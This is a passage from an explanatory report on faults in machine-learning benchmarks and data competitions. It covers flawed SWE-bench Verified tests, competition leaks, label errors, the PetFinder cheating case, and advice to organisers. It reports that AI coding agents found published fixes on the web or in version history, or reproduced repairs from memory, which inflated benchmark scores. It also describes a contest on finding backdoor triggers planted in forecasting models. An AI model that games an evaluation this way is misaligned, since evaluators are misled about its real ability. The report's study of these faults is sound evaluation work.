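The maintainers removed the later code from new copies of the tasks. They said the fault had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, but the true fraction could have been higher, because the researchers' first search had been quick and there was no automatic way to check the old logs.

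### Tests that rejected correct repairs

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause, so it had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults.

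| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the repair | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the task never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the instructions, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

People rechecked only the tasks that a model had failed, as in a model-guided search for wrong labels, so the 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, and the 362 tasks that were not rechecked may include more flawed ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score possible without guessing what the tests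 required.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them referred to release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI then tested models from three companies, and each could reproduce the developers' original repair or the exact wording of some tasks from memory. A model that has memorized the repair can also supply the function name the tests expect, so memorization and the tests' reliance on specific names made each other worse.

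An audit of failures cannot find tests that are too lenient. Researchers who wrote extra tests for SWE-bench found 345 incorrect repairs that the original tests had accepted, and correcting those results changed 11 positions in the SWE-bench Verified ranking.

The faulty tests had been in use for about 18 months when OpenAI published its audit in February 2026. The company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found less contamination, but still some.

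### The same fault in newer benchmarks

Agents still found published answers after the switch to a newer benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a revised version of that benchmark that blocks such lookups. GLM-5.2's score differed by 21.48 percentage points between the original and blocked conditions. In 2026, Cursor, a company that makes programming software, audited runs by Claude Opus 4.8. The model had found the published fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in the program's version history in 9%.

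These agents may have treated using an existing repair as sensible, since a programmer who found one would normally use it. The score is misleading because the benchmark is meant to measure what an agent can do when no repair exists.

Some developers do report such faults. While testing its own models, the AI company Poolside found that all four agent benchmarks it used let agents look up answers, either on the web or in the stored history. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Poolside removed the history from its copies, sent the corrections to the benchmarks' organisers and checked its own runs, in which it found no significant cheating. A developer whose models don't exploit a fault has a good reason to report it, because the fault helps only its rivals.

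## How strong the evidence is and what competitions miss

Most of the evidence that entrants find faults comes from individual contests. This table lists some of the best-documented cases.

| Contest | Fault | Who noticed it | When | What the organisers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup 2008 | Patient IDs predicted cancer | Winning team | During the contest | Explained the cause afterwards |
| INFORMS 2010 | Data included later share prices | Many leading teams | During the contest | Published a second ranking |
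| Social Network Challenge 2011 | Answers were on Flickr | Winning team | During the contest | Accepted the entry |
| Personalized Medicine (Kaggle) | Test answers were on a public website | One team | During the contest | Released a second test set |
| PetFinder 2019 | Winning code contained test answers | Sixth-placed entrant | Nine months after the close | Disqualified the winners |
| KiTS19 | Wrong training labels | Several teams | Before and after the data freeze | Corrected some at once, the rest after the contest |
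| Global Wheat 2020 | Wrong labels | Several teams | Not dated | Corrected them after the contest |
| Virtual Cell 2025 | Exaggeration raised scores | Several teams | Before the deadline | Kept the formula, added a prize |
| Aquaculture ponds 2026 | Test rows were in label order | One entrant | The day after opening | Replaced the test set |
| ESA spacecraft anomalies 2025 | Operators' reports omitted anomalies | Organisers | Before launch | Added the labels |
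| Global Wheat 2020 | One collection dominated the average | Organisers | After the contest | Planned a new average |
| ULS23 | Error in the diameter score | Apparently the organisers | During the practice phase | Fixed the code and re-scored |
| Open Polymer 2025 | Test polymers were already public | Organisers | During the contest | Made new test sets |
| Ariel 2025 | Unrealistic transit times | Unclear | During the contest | Updated the data |
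| An AIcrowd contest | Error in compiling the results | Unclear | After announcing winners | Corrected the ranking |

The aquaculture case is unusually clear. Two United Nations agencies, the FAO and the ITU, ran the contest on Zindi, and entrants had to identify fish ponds from satellite measurements. On 9 June 2026, the day after it opened, BigZ (2026) pointed out in *Critical Data Leakage* that the training file listed all 570 examples without ponds before the 393 with ponds. To check whether the test file had the same order, BigZ calculated each input's correlation with the label in the training data and with the row number in the test data. The two lists of correlations were themselves correlated at 0.911. If the test rows had been shuffled, the row number would have been unrelated to the inputs.

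An entrant could therefore get a perfect score by giving later rows higher probabilities. Another entrant reproduced the result the following morning. On 25 June, meganomaly (2026) announced a new test set in *Challenge Update*, thanked those who had raised concerns and apologised for the delay. The leaderboard already showed a score of 1.0 when BigZ wrote, so someone else may have found and used the leak first.

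The European Space Agency (ESA) found errors in its own benchmark of spacecraft measurements without relying on competitors. ESA used the benchmark in a 2025 Kaggle contest, and *The Making of the European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2025) describes more than a year of work on it. The engineers first marked every anomaly that the spacecraft's operators had reported. Detection algorithms then flagged other events. Most of these were planned, such as manoeuvres, but several were genuine anomalies missing from the operators' reports. The team labelled those as anomalies and put the planned events in a separate category, so that a detector would not lose points for flagging them. A later paper, *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues), adds that after initial experiments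 the team judged the data from one of the three spacecraft unsuitable for comparing algorithms.

These accounts credit ESA's own team and its software. The first appeared soon after the contest opened, so it could not cover what the entrants later found.

It is unclear who found the errors in the last two rows. The Ariel contest was about observations of planets passing in front of their stars. The entrant horikitasaku writes in *NeurIPS - Ariel Data Challenge 2025 Review* that the original data ignored the planets' orbital periods and were updated around 19 July. AIcrowd's *An update on Task 1 API Track Winners* attributes its wrong list of winners to an error on the platform's side. In either case, an entrant may have complained first.

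### Which cases become public

Entrants noticed nine of the fifteen faults in the table and organisers noticed four, but the real difference may be smaller. Organisers can fix a mistake before launch without telling anyone, while an entrant who finds one often posts about it on a public forum or writes a paper about how it helped them win.

Suppose 100 contests have one fault each. Organisers find 40 of the faults, entrants find 20, and nobody finds the other 40. If 15 of the entrants' discoveries become public but only 5 of the organisers' do, the public record will include three times as many faults found by entrants as by organisers, even though entrants found half as many. The record will also omit the 40 faults that nobody found.

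The same problem affects audits that start from suspicious answers. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark on long documents, drew its corrections from questions on which one system confidently disagreed with the answer key. This was an efficient way to find mistakes, but nobody has checked a random sample, so the overall error rate is unknown. Reviewers also could not prove the key wrong on about 95 questions where a capable system disagreed with it.

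A better measure would come from choosing contests without regard to whether anyone had reported a problem, then looking for faults in each.

### What Kaggle's records show

The closest thing to such a count is *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019). They used Kaggle's public records of 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, to test whether entrants had tuned their models so closely to the public test set that the public scores were misleading. In most of these contests, Kaggle had split the test data at random into public and private parts, so a model should have scored about the same on both unless such tuning had occurred.

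One study compared public and private scores for all submissions, and then for the top 10%. For contests scored by accuracy, it also tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. It found little sign of overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

This seems to conflict with Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin's account of the Higgs challenge, in which a team that had tuned to the public score fell from first place to eighth. But when many teams have nearly the same score, a tiny change can move a team several places, which is why Roelofs and colleagues compared scores rather than ranks. Overfitting that is too small to matter to a researcher choosing a method can still decide who wins a prize. The five metrics that Roelofs and colleagues studied also did not include the Higgs metric.

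A large drop from the public to the private leaderboard score does not always come from overfitting. In ESA's anomaly contest, the entry described in *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) came first on the public leaderboard with 0.931 and third on the private one with 0.853. Its score may have dropped because it was tuned to the public data or because the private data was harder.

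In some of the 120 contests, public and private scores differed noticeably. Roelofs and colleagues read the forums and data descriptions to find out why, and their appendix gives possible causes for 19 of these contests.

| Possible cause | Contests |
|---|---|
| Public and private data differed systematically | 6 |
| Entrants knew which test examples were public | 4 |
| The organisers released the test data in two stages | 4 |
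| The test set was very small | 3 |
| The public and private leaderboards were identical | 1 |
| The organisers released a second test set by accident | 1 |

These 19 contests are 16% of the total, but they shouldn't all be counted as mistakes, because some organisers intended the arrangement. Three contests on brain data, for example, put different people's recordings in the public and private sets, which may be a reasonable way to test a model on new patients. The clearest mistakes are the accidental release and the Personalized Medicine contest, which needed a second stage because a team had found the first stage's answers on a public website.

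The method also misses some of the worst faults. The INFORMS stock contest and the Social Network Challenge, both included in the 120 contests, had serious leaks, but neither is among the 19. A leak that works equally well on the public and private data raises both scores by the same amount, so it creates no gap between them.

The cervical-image contest in which Whitehill worked out the labels from the scores is on the list, but the appendix attributes the gap to the two-stage release. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of 15 years of the platform's records, has the same limitation. It identifies the contests with the largest differences between public and private scores, which is a sensible place to start looking for faults, but someone still has to read the forums and inspect the data.

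Roelofs and colleagues also question whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle normally limits daily submissions. Entrants might well overfit more without that limit.

### What medical researchers worried about

For *Is the winner really the best?* (2018), Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues reviewed 150 contests on biomedical images held by the end of 2016 and sent researchers a questionnaire about the problems they had encountered.

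The questionnaire went to colleagues, mailing lists and conference organisers, and 295 people from 23 countries submitted it. The detailed analysis used the 129 who answered more than half of the questions. Of these, 63% had entered a contest and 31% had organised one. The most common concern about annotation, at 33%, was the quality of the reference labels, including errors, bias and reliance on a single annotator. Among organisers, 27% had had problems producing the labels.

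If 31% of the 129 respondents were organisers, that last figure of 27% represents about 11 of roughly 40 people. Even if those organisers had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 40%. They were not a random sample, and people who had struggled with contests may have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about them.

The survey is reasonable evidence that experienced people considered label quality a serious problem. It does not measure how many labels were wrong, because organisers who struggle with labelling can still end up with good labels, and others can produce bad labels without noticing. It also had no question about whether entrants or organisers had found the errors.

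Maier-Hein and colleagues' review of the contests gives firmer evidence that labels can affect results. For four tasks from 2015, they had separate labels from two or more annotators and ranked the entries using each annotator's labels in turn. Across 13 comparisons between annotators, the ranking changed in 15% when entries were scored with the Dice coefficient and in 62% when they were scored with a measure based on the distance between the edges of two outlines.

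They also found that the published record is too incomplete for a reliable count of faults. Only 56% of the contests had published their results in a journal or conference proceedings. The organisers had not described how they produced the labels for 66% of the tasks, and they had discussed possible sources of error in the labels for only 28%. Some organisers may therefore have found faults that they never wrote down.

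Northcutt and colleagues have since measured label errors directly in ten popular datasets, and later audits have done so for language-model benchmarks. These studies leave little doubt that errors are common, but they don't measure what share of those errors competition entrants found.

### When reporting pays

A team that finds a fault has to decide whether to tell the organisers. Suppose the prize is $10,000 and the organisers fix any reported fault. The probabilities in this table are invented.

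| Situation | Chance of winning if silent | Chance after a report | Value of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this team has found a leak | 60% | 10% | −$5,000 |
| Fifty teams have found the leak and tie for first | 2% | 10% | +$800 |
| Only this team has corrected some wrong labels | 12% | 10% | −$200 |

Teams have a reason to hide a leak that few others know about. Once many teams know, it gives no one an advantage, and a good team would rather report it and compete on the real task. This fits the aquaculture contest, where anyone who looked at the order of the training file could have guessed the leak. As a commenter pointed out, entrants would also have to share their code at the end, so a team relying on row numbers would probably have been caught.

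Keeping quiet about wrong labels is worth only $200 in this example, and many people would give that up to be helpful or to get other teams' corrections in return. On these assumptions, entrants will mostly report obvious leaks and ordinary label errors, while subtle leaks stay hidden.

Using a leak may also break the rules. Consider a team that would finish far down the ranking without it, so that reporting is worth almost nothing. If the chance of being caught is d and the penalty is L, on top of losing the prize, cheating pays when

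(1 − d) × 10,000 > d × L

With no penalty beyond returning the money, cheating pays unless the team is certain to be caught. With a penalty worth $40,000, it pays only if the chance of being caught is below 20%.

### The PetFinder case

In 2019 PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet-adoption site, ran a Kaggle contest on predicting how quickly a pet would be adopted. In its notice of the results, *Updates On 10th Apr 2019* (2019), the site mentions 2,000 teams and three months of work, and congratulates the "well-deserved winners". The first prize was $10,000.

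The winning team had obtained the test answers, probably by scraping them from Kaggle or PetFinder's site. According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the team encoded the answers in its program and hid the decoding in layers of functions with generic names like "process". It used the true answer for only one pet in ten to keep the score believable.

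Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth while still at school, discovered this nine months after the contest closed. He had volunteered to help PetFinder build the winning programs into its website and was working through the code. He calculated that without the hidden answers the team would have scored 0.4275 and finished in about 100th place.

The published numbers are not quite consistent. Vice reports a winning score of 0.912, where 1.0 is perfect. But correcting one prediction in ten should close only about a tenth of the gap between 0.43 and 1, giving a score of about 0.48, which would also have looked much more believable. The 0.912 may come from a different part of the test data, or the team may have used the answers for more than one prediction in ten.

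Kaggle permanently banned the team member it considered mainly responsible, and he also lost his job. These losses were probably worth far more to him than his share of the prize, but they could have deterred him only if he expected to be caught. He said he cared about Kaggle's ranking points rather than the money, so he stood to gain more than his share of the prize.

The table counts this fault as found by an entrant, but the contest itself had failed to expose it. Minixhofer, a rival entrant, found it because PetFinder wanted to use the code and let him read it. As far as he knew, he was the only volunteer who had kept working. If PetFinder had paid the prizes without trying to use the code, the result would probably still stand.

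No one can say how many similar cases remain hidden, and a flaw in the platform can make them even easier to hide. Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API* describes how users discussed a way to read private scores through Kaggle's programming interface. Kaggle then fixed the flaw, but anyone who had used it earlier could have chosen their final entry by its private score, and nothing in their code would have looked wrong.

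### Faults that no entrant gains by reporting

Competitions can miss faults that help every team equally. Suppose many test patients also appear in the training data, and this adds 0.05 to every team's accuracy. The ranking is unchanged, so no team gains by exposing the overlap. The organisers pick the right winner but publish an accuracy of 0.90 for a program that would reach only 0.85 on new patients.

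Using data from a single hospital has a similar effect. In the contests that Maier-Hein and colleagues reviewed, the median number of institutions was one, and only 17% of the tasks used data from several centres. Every entrant benefits when the test images come from the same scanners as the training images, so the results don't show how much performance would change at a hospital with different scanners.

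Entrants also have little reason to ask whether the task is worth doing. PetFinder wanted to improve pets' profiles so that more pets would find homes, but the contest scored entrants on predicting how soon each pet would be adopted. A model might predict this well from a pet's age and breed, which shelters can't change. Minixhofer found that putting the winning programs to use was slow for this reason. Two thousand teams had spent three months improving a score only loosely connected to the goal, a problem that a perfect dataset would not have fixed.

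Answering questions like this usually requires the people who will use the results. When ESA's algorithms found real anomalies that had no effect on a mission, the engineers and operators debated whether to label them. They decided to do so, partly to avoid penalising algorithms for correct detections. An entrant with only the anonymised measurements could not have known that the question existed.

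Maier-Hein and colleagues found a weakness in scoring that entrants would have had more reason to exploit than to report. Some contests ignored missing results when averaging. The researchers took 56 tasks from 2015 and removed each program's worst outlines, those with a Dice score below 0.5, which a person could often spot by eye. With missing results ignored, 25% of the 419 losing programs would have come first if they alone had left out those outlines, though the analysis doesn't show that any entrant did this.

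### False reports

An entrant can be wrong about a particular label even when the dataset does contain errors. In a 2025 Zindi contest on counting solar equipment in images from Madagascar, Mohamed_Elnageeb (2025), in *Wrong labels?*, questioned a label that gave eight boilers and no panels, because he thought he could see three boilers and seven panels. Four minutes later someone replied that the label was right, and he agreed that he had been mistaken. But two weeks later another entrant wrote that some labels really were wrong, and described an image full of solar panels with none labelled.

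A DrivenData contest on children's speech produced a more confusing case. In the forum thread *Bad training samples*, an entrant reported that a recording labelled 1 did not seem to contain a word, and argued that the label should be 0. Someone replied that the organisers had used voice cloning to protect the children's privacy, so some clips were expected to sound odd. The labels described what the child had said in the original recording.

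The odd sound was therefore not a fault in itself. But if the cloning had removed the word, the label would be true of the child and impossible to predict from the clip. Another reply acknowledged that some manual labels might be wrong, said the training data would not change during the contest, and asked for the names of any other suspicious files. The thread doesn't establish whether this label was correct.

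Such cases complicate any count of faults based on forum posts. Counting every complaint would include mistaken reports and deliberate design choices, while counting only those that organisers confirmed would miss correct reports that nobody answered. If an expert needs 30 minutes to check each report and 40% of reports are correct, each confirmed fault takes 75 minutes of work on average, which is manageable for a contest with a dozen reports but not for one with thousands.

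### Planting known errors

A controlled test would involve planting errors and seeing who finds them. ESA's 2025 Trojan Horse Hunt, described in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026), came close. The organisers made 45 altered copies of a model that forecasts spacecraft measurements. They trained each copy to react to its own secret pattern, called a trigger, by repeating it in the forecast. Entrants had to reconstruct the triggers, and because the organisers had made them, they could measure exactly how close each team came.

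The score was the average error as a fraction of the trigger's range. An all-zero answer scored 0.173, the organisers' method 0.150, and the winner 0.044. Of the 217 teams, only half beat the all-zero answer and 34% beat the organisers' method. Many of those successes came from teams reusing one publicly shared program, and only 14 teams improved on it. There were therefore far fewer independent searches than teams.

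One of the 45 triggers was blank, which made it a useful check for false discoveries. The runner-up's search repeatedly failed to converge on an answer for that model, so the team entered zeros by hand.

This contest measured whether teams can find a hidden problem when they know it exists and get paid for finding it. In an ordinary contest, entrants don't know whether a problem exists, and they may lose the prize if they report one. A test of ordinary contests would have to keep those conditions.

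An organiser could start with a dataset whose labels several experts had checked, change 100 of the training labels, and give a list of the changes to someone outside the contest. The rules would warn entrants that the data might contain deliberate errors. Before launch, the organiser's own reviewers would get a fixed amount of time to check the same data. Afterwards, the organiser could compare how many planted errors each group reported, how quickly, and with how many false alarms.

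Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural ones remain. If entrants report 60 of the 100 planted errors and another 30 that the organiser had not known about, the estimated number of natural errors is

30 / 0.6 = 50

so about 20 are still in the data. This assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If entrants find only 30% of the natural errors, there are 100 of them and 70 remain. Swapping labels at random would produce mistakes that are too obvious, so the organiser should copy the kinds of mistake that annotators really make.

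Leaks would be much harder to study this way. A contest can contain a hundred wrong labels but perhaps only one planted leak, so each contest would show only whether someone reported that leak. If paying for reports raised the chance that someone reports a leak from 40% to 70%, researchers would need about 40 contests with payment and 40 without to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large an increase. That would be feasible for a platform that runs hundreds of contests but not for a single organiser.

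## What organisers can do

Organisers can fix a fault easily before anyone has built a model on the data. After that, some teams lose part of their work with almost every fix. Much of the advice to organisers is therefore about the months before launch, and it is based more on experience than on experiments.

### Before launch

Organisers can run several useful checks without any entrants. They can put trivial predictions through the scoring code to find metrics and programs that reward the wrong behaviour. To catch leaks and shortcuts, they can train a model on only the information that shouldn't matter. Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, recommend this for any variable that might bias the results, such as the time of a recording or the person who made it. They describe a contest to predict personality scores from audio and video, in which one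 team ignored more than 60 hours of recordings and got promising results from age, gender and the number of sessions alone. In the aquaculture contest, the row number alone would have given a perfect score.

Egele and colleagues also advise checking that every measurement of a quantity uses the same unit, which could have caught the mixture of kelvin and Celsius in the polymer contest. Leaks of future information are harder to find after the data has been collected, so whoever collects it should record when each value became known, as learn-predict separation requires.

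Organisers may also discover that their data pose a narrower problem than they intended. *How to Host a Data Competition* (Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 contest for US government laboratories on detecting radioactive material from a moving vehicle. The first version of the simulation covered one stretch of a single street, in one direction. When the organisers examined its output, the runs were so alike that the task amounted to finding a source on that street. The simulation team added variety before launch. Entrants would have had little reason to report this problem, because it made the task easier for all of them.

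Escalante and colleagues suggest holding an "inverted competition" among the organisers, who submit datasets instead of models. They then run a fixed set of baseline methods on each dataset and score the results from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). A dataset's intrinsic difficulty is the gap between the best score and 1, and its modelling difficulty is the gap between the best and worst scores. The organisers choose the datasets with the highest ratio of modelling difficulty to intrinsic difficulty, since these separate good methods from bad ones most clearly.

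| Dataset | Best score | Worst score | Intrinsic difficulty | Modelling difficulty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| C, with a leak that only one baseline uses | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 59 |

Dataset C wins easily because of its leak. The procedure sets the difficulty but doesn't search for faults, so organisers who use it should check the winning dataset most carefully. They could make it a search for faults by having half of the team plant a leak or some wrong labels for the other half to find.

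A small dry run catches unclear instructions, broken file formats and errors in the scoring code. Testing takes work, and *AI Competitions and Benchmarks, Practical issues* (2024) lists it as a separate item in its estimate of the work involved. The organiser also loses the testers as entrants. Zindi's *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines*, for example, bars anyone who helped to design a contest or prepare its data. Escalante and colleagues suggest instead asking people the organisers know well to enter as soon as the contest opens and report any flaws.

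### A public trial phase

Even thorough checks will miss some faults. When Zindi introduced its policy on leaks in *ANNOUNCEMENT* (2020), it acknowledged that it can't always find them before a contest starts. A trial phase lets entrants look for faults while the organiser can still change almost anything, including the metric. Anderson-Cook and colleagues point out that in an ordinary contest, the organiser must set the metric before seeing any entries and can't improve it later based on them.

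PhysioNet's yearly medical contest, described in *The Future AI in Healthcare* (2020), begins with a phase in which the public comments on the data and the proposed metric. A team must make at least one successful entry in this phase to be eligible for a prize. The contest then closes for a week while the organisers decide what to change. The official phase lasts at least four months, and the public leaderboard uses less than 30% of the hidden test data.

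Requiring an early entry addresses the main weakness of the KiTS19 label review, which ended before most teams had downloaded the data. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (2025) reports 451 submissions in the trial phase and 866 in the official phase of PhysioNet's 2025 contest on detecting Chagas disease from heart recordings. About a third of the submissions came while the organisers could still change the contest. But 75 of the 451 arrived on the last day of the trial, and submissions failed to run almost as often in the official phase (57%) as in the trial (59%).

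PhysioNet made substantial changes after the 2026 trial, releasing updated data and scoring code, along with new metrics that take age into account and reward entrants' programs for identifying cognitive impairment in younger patients. It attributed the changes to its own observations and to entrants' feedback. This is reasonable evidence that a trial phase improves a contest, although there was no contest without a trial for comparison. Some useful reports still come too late. PhysioNet told entrants that this happens every year and urged them to share their ideas before the trial ended.

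### One frame late

A later fault can still be easy to repair if someone reports it early enough. In the MABe challenge, entrants classified animals' behaviour in each frame of a recording. While exploring the data, the entrant Johnowhitaker noticed that the labels were out of step with the recordings. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, announced that the organisers had accidentally shifted the labels by one frame. They uploaded a corrected dataset, recalculated the baselines for all the tasks and rescored every existing submission. They also thanked Johnowhitaker by name.

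The organisers expected only small changes in the scores, which makes sense for long behaviours. If an animal grooms itself for 30 frames and the labels start and end one frame late, a model that marks the right frames matches 29 of the 30 labelled frames, but it matches only two of three if the behaviour lasts three frames.

Rescoring alone would not have been enough, because a model trained on the late labels learns to answer one frame late. The correction therefore lowers its score until the team retrains it. In the announcement, the organisers told all teams to download the new data immediately.

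### Reports, versions and reserves

Entrants need one place to report faults and one place where every team will see the response. Using the same place for both is not always wise. When BigZ explained the aquaculture leak on the public forum, the post included instructions for getting a perfect score. Five days later, about 19 people had perfect scores, according to *High Alert* (2026). A private report would have spread the exploit less, but it would also have been easier for the organisers to ignore. Even with the post public, they took two weeks to respond publicly.

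Contests could adopt a compromise from software security, where researchers report a flaw privately and publish it after an agreed period, whether or not the company has fixed it. Organisers could have two days to tell every team that they were investigating, and the entrant could publish the details after perhaps a week. In *This level of silence is not acceptable*, Koleshjr (2026) asked the aquaculture organisers for much the same: a prompt acknowledgement, an update on the investigation, a decision, and a statement of which submissions would still count. Zindi apologised the same evening.

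Every change to the data also needs a version number and an announcement. In April, Buchakchiyskiy (2026) reported in *Different dataset versions exist on Kaggle?* that the PhysioNet training set had shrunk from 780 recordings to 622. He noticed only because his model did much worse than that of a teammate who had a different version. The organisers replied within minutes that they had removed patients who had a diagnosis of cognitive impairment at the time of their sleep study or shortly after. The correction was sensible, and Kaggle had numbered the versions, but Buchakchiyskiy could find no announcement of the change. A short list of what changed and why would have saved the team some confusion.

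Organisers should also reserve some test data that no entrant has seen and no leaderboard has used. Zindi took so long to replace the aquaculture test set partly because it was waiting for more data. The Ladder can slow entrants who try to learn labels from their scores, but once they know the labels, only fresh data will help. For contests on generative AI, the reserved data must also stay off outside companies' servers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that test data should count as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model.

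### The Barbados contest

Organisers eventually have to stop changing the data so that teams can finish their work. This freeze is much harder on teams if they can't correct errors themselves.

The Barbados Lands and Surveys Plot Automation Challenge ran on Zindi from 1 August to 19 October 2025, with $10,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote programs to read scanned survey plans, extract details such as the surveyor's name, and outline each plot of land. *Data manipulation advice* (3B, 2025) quotes a clause, new to this contest, stating that "manual labeling or Excel will lead to disqualification".

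On 21 September, Joseph_gitau (2025), in *Data Inconsistencies in the Training Dataset*, listed mistakes in the training labels. One plan named Sophia D. Ward as the surveyor, but the label was "Kenneth Ward". Another plan's address label was the name of a bank. Joseph_gitau counted 13 surveyors' names that were wrong and 552 that were missing middle initials, and asked for corrected data or permission to correct it. Other entrants asked whether the ban covered the training data or only the test data.

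Zindi answered on 17 October, 26 days later and two days before the deadline. Amy_Bray (2025) reported in *Feedback on Evaluation* that a manual review had corrected both test sets, but that the training data might still contain inconsistencies. A colleague confirmed that entrants could not correct these by hand.

Entrants therefore had to train on labels with known errors and were scored on a test set without most of them. The text metric was word error rate, which divides the number of missing, extra and wrong words by the number of words in the correct answer. A program that has learned from the training labels to drop initials will read "Sophia D. Ward" as "Sophia Ward" and get an error of 1/3 on that name. Amy_Bray explained that Zindi had chosen word error rate because some test labels were still inconsistent about initials. It is more forgiving than requiring an exact match, but one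 missing initial still adds a lot to the error on a short name.

Some entrants plausibly assumed that the ban existed because the host wanted to rerun the winning method on a larger collection, where correcting labels by hand would take too long. But a few hundred corrections to the training data would not necessarily prevent this, because the finished program would still have to read new plans by itself. DrivenData allowed such corrections in another contest. According to *Fixing wrongly labelled images*, entrants could annotate training images if they submitted the annotations with their solution, but they could not annotate test images.

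Zindi's delay in answering probably did more harm than the rule itself. One entrant had spent weeks on a strategy for outlining the plots and wrote that revising it in two days would be extremely challenging. If Zindi had given the same answer in September, the teams could have planned for it.

### Paying for reports

In the earlier example, the only team to find a leak lost $5,000 in expected winnings by reporting it. A reward would have to make up for that loss. But the team must also consider that a rival may report the leak first, in which case staying silent gains it nothing. If the chance of this is q, a reward R is large enough when

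R > (1 − q) × 5,000

If the team thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival will report the leak, a reward of just over $1,000 is enough. Paying only the first team to report helps raise this estimate, because each team knows that the others also want the money.

Organisers can also discourage competitors from keeping leaks to themselves. Zindi may disqualify a winning solution that uses a leak, and it reviews the code of the top ten teams after every contest. Competitors who cheat lose points and cannot win prizes for six months after a first offence, and are banned after a second. Zindi's rules include no reward for reporting a leak.

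Reports of wrong labels should need much smaller rewards, and public credit may be enough. Some entrants report even serious leaks without a reward. In a 2020 bird-call contest whose only prize was Zindi points, one entrant asked the platform to remove their own submission, which they believed had 909 of 911 answers right (*Data Leak*, 2020).

The evidence on paying people to report errors is mixed. Bug bounties attract many reports, but Humanity's Last Exam offered rewards and still had many wrong answers months later. It seems sensible to pay only for confirmed errors, and to pay more for those that affect the ranking, so that organisers don't spend the contest checking trivial reports.

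### Deciding what to do about a fault

An organiser who receives a report in the middle of a contest could follow these steps:

1. Tell every team that there may be a problem, without explaining how to exploit it.
2. Confirm the fault. Someone who did not prepare the data should reproduce it.
3. Find out whether entrants can work out the hidden test answers.
4. Estimate how much the fault affects the ranks.
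5. Choose the least disruptive repair that makes the ranking meaningful again, and announce it with a date.

If labels or scoring code are wrong, the organiser can do the fourth step by privately rescoring all current submissions. If the metric is accuracy, the organiser can also quickly calculate an upper limit on the effect of wrong labels. Correcting one of n test labels can lower one team's score by 1/n and raise another's by 1/n, so correcting k labels changes the gap between two teams by at most 2k/n. For example, correcting three labels out of 1,000 changes a gap by at most 0.006. If the gaps around the prize places are all larger than this limit, the organiser can record the errors and correct them after the contest.

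Organisers need a different test for leaks, because they don't know which teams are using them. They can build a model that uses only the leak and see where it would rank. If it would finish near the top, the leaderboard is no longer a good guide to which teams have solved the task.

| Choice | When it fits | Cost to teams that have done the work |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and rescore | Labels or code are wrong, but the answers are still secret. | Ranks change, some teams must retrain, and teams that had worked around the fault lose their advantage. |
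| Replace the test set | Entrants can work out the answers. | All earlier scores are void. |
| Forbid the exploit | The organiser can inspect the code. | Teams that used it, perhaps innocently, must start again. |
| Permit it for everyone | There are no new data, and every team can use the leak. | Work on the intended task counts for little. |
| Cancel or relaunch | The data cannot support the task. | Nobody gets a result from the original contest. |

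Rescoring can take longer than expected. In one contest on AIcrowd, the organisers changed how they divided the test data between the public and final leaderboards and reran more than 1,000 submissions. *UPDATE / EXTENSION* records that this took several days and that teams got an extra week. *Final deadline extension to Feb 9th 2025!* (LindaSt, 2025) announced a two-week extension in another contest because of data problems and slow re-evaluation. Extensions only partly make up for the delay, since some entrants won't have another free week.

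In the aquaculture contest, entrants proposed that the organisers shuffle the test rows and rescore the existing submissions, which would have taken less work than making a new test set. Shuffling would have stopped newcomers from using the row numbers, but anyone with the original file could have recovered the order by matching the satellite measurements in the two files. Submissions that had already used the leak would also have kept their perfect scores, because their answers would still have been matched to the right ponds.

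The organisers were therefore right to replace the test set. They did this 17 days after the competition opened, with 52 days left, and added the old test data to the training set. But they also removed latitude and longitude and hid all but four to six months of measurements for each new test example. meganomaly explained that this would make the test more realistic. Teams that had built models for a full year of data then had to change their methods, whereas they would have lost only their scores if the new test set had kept the same format.

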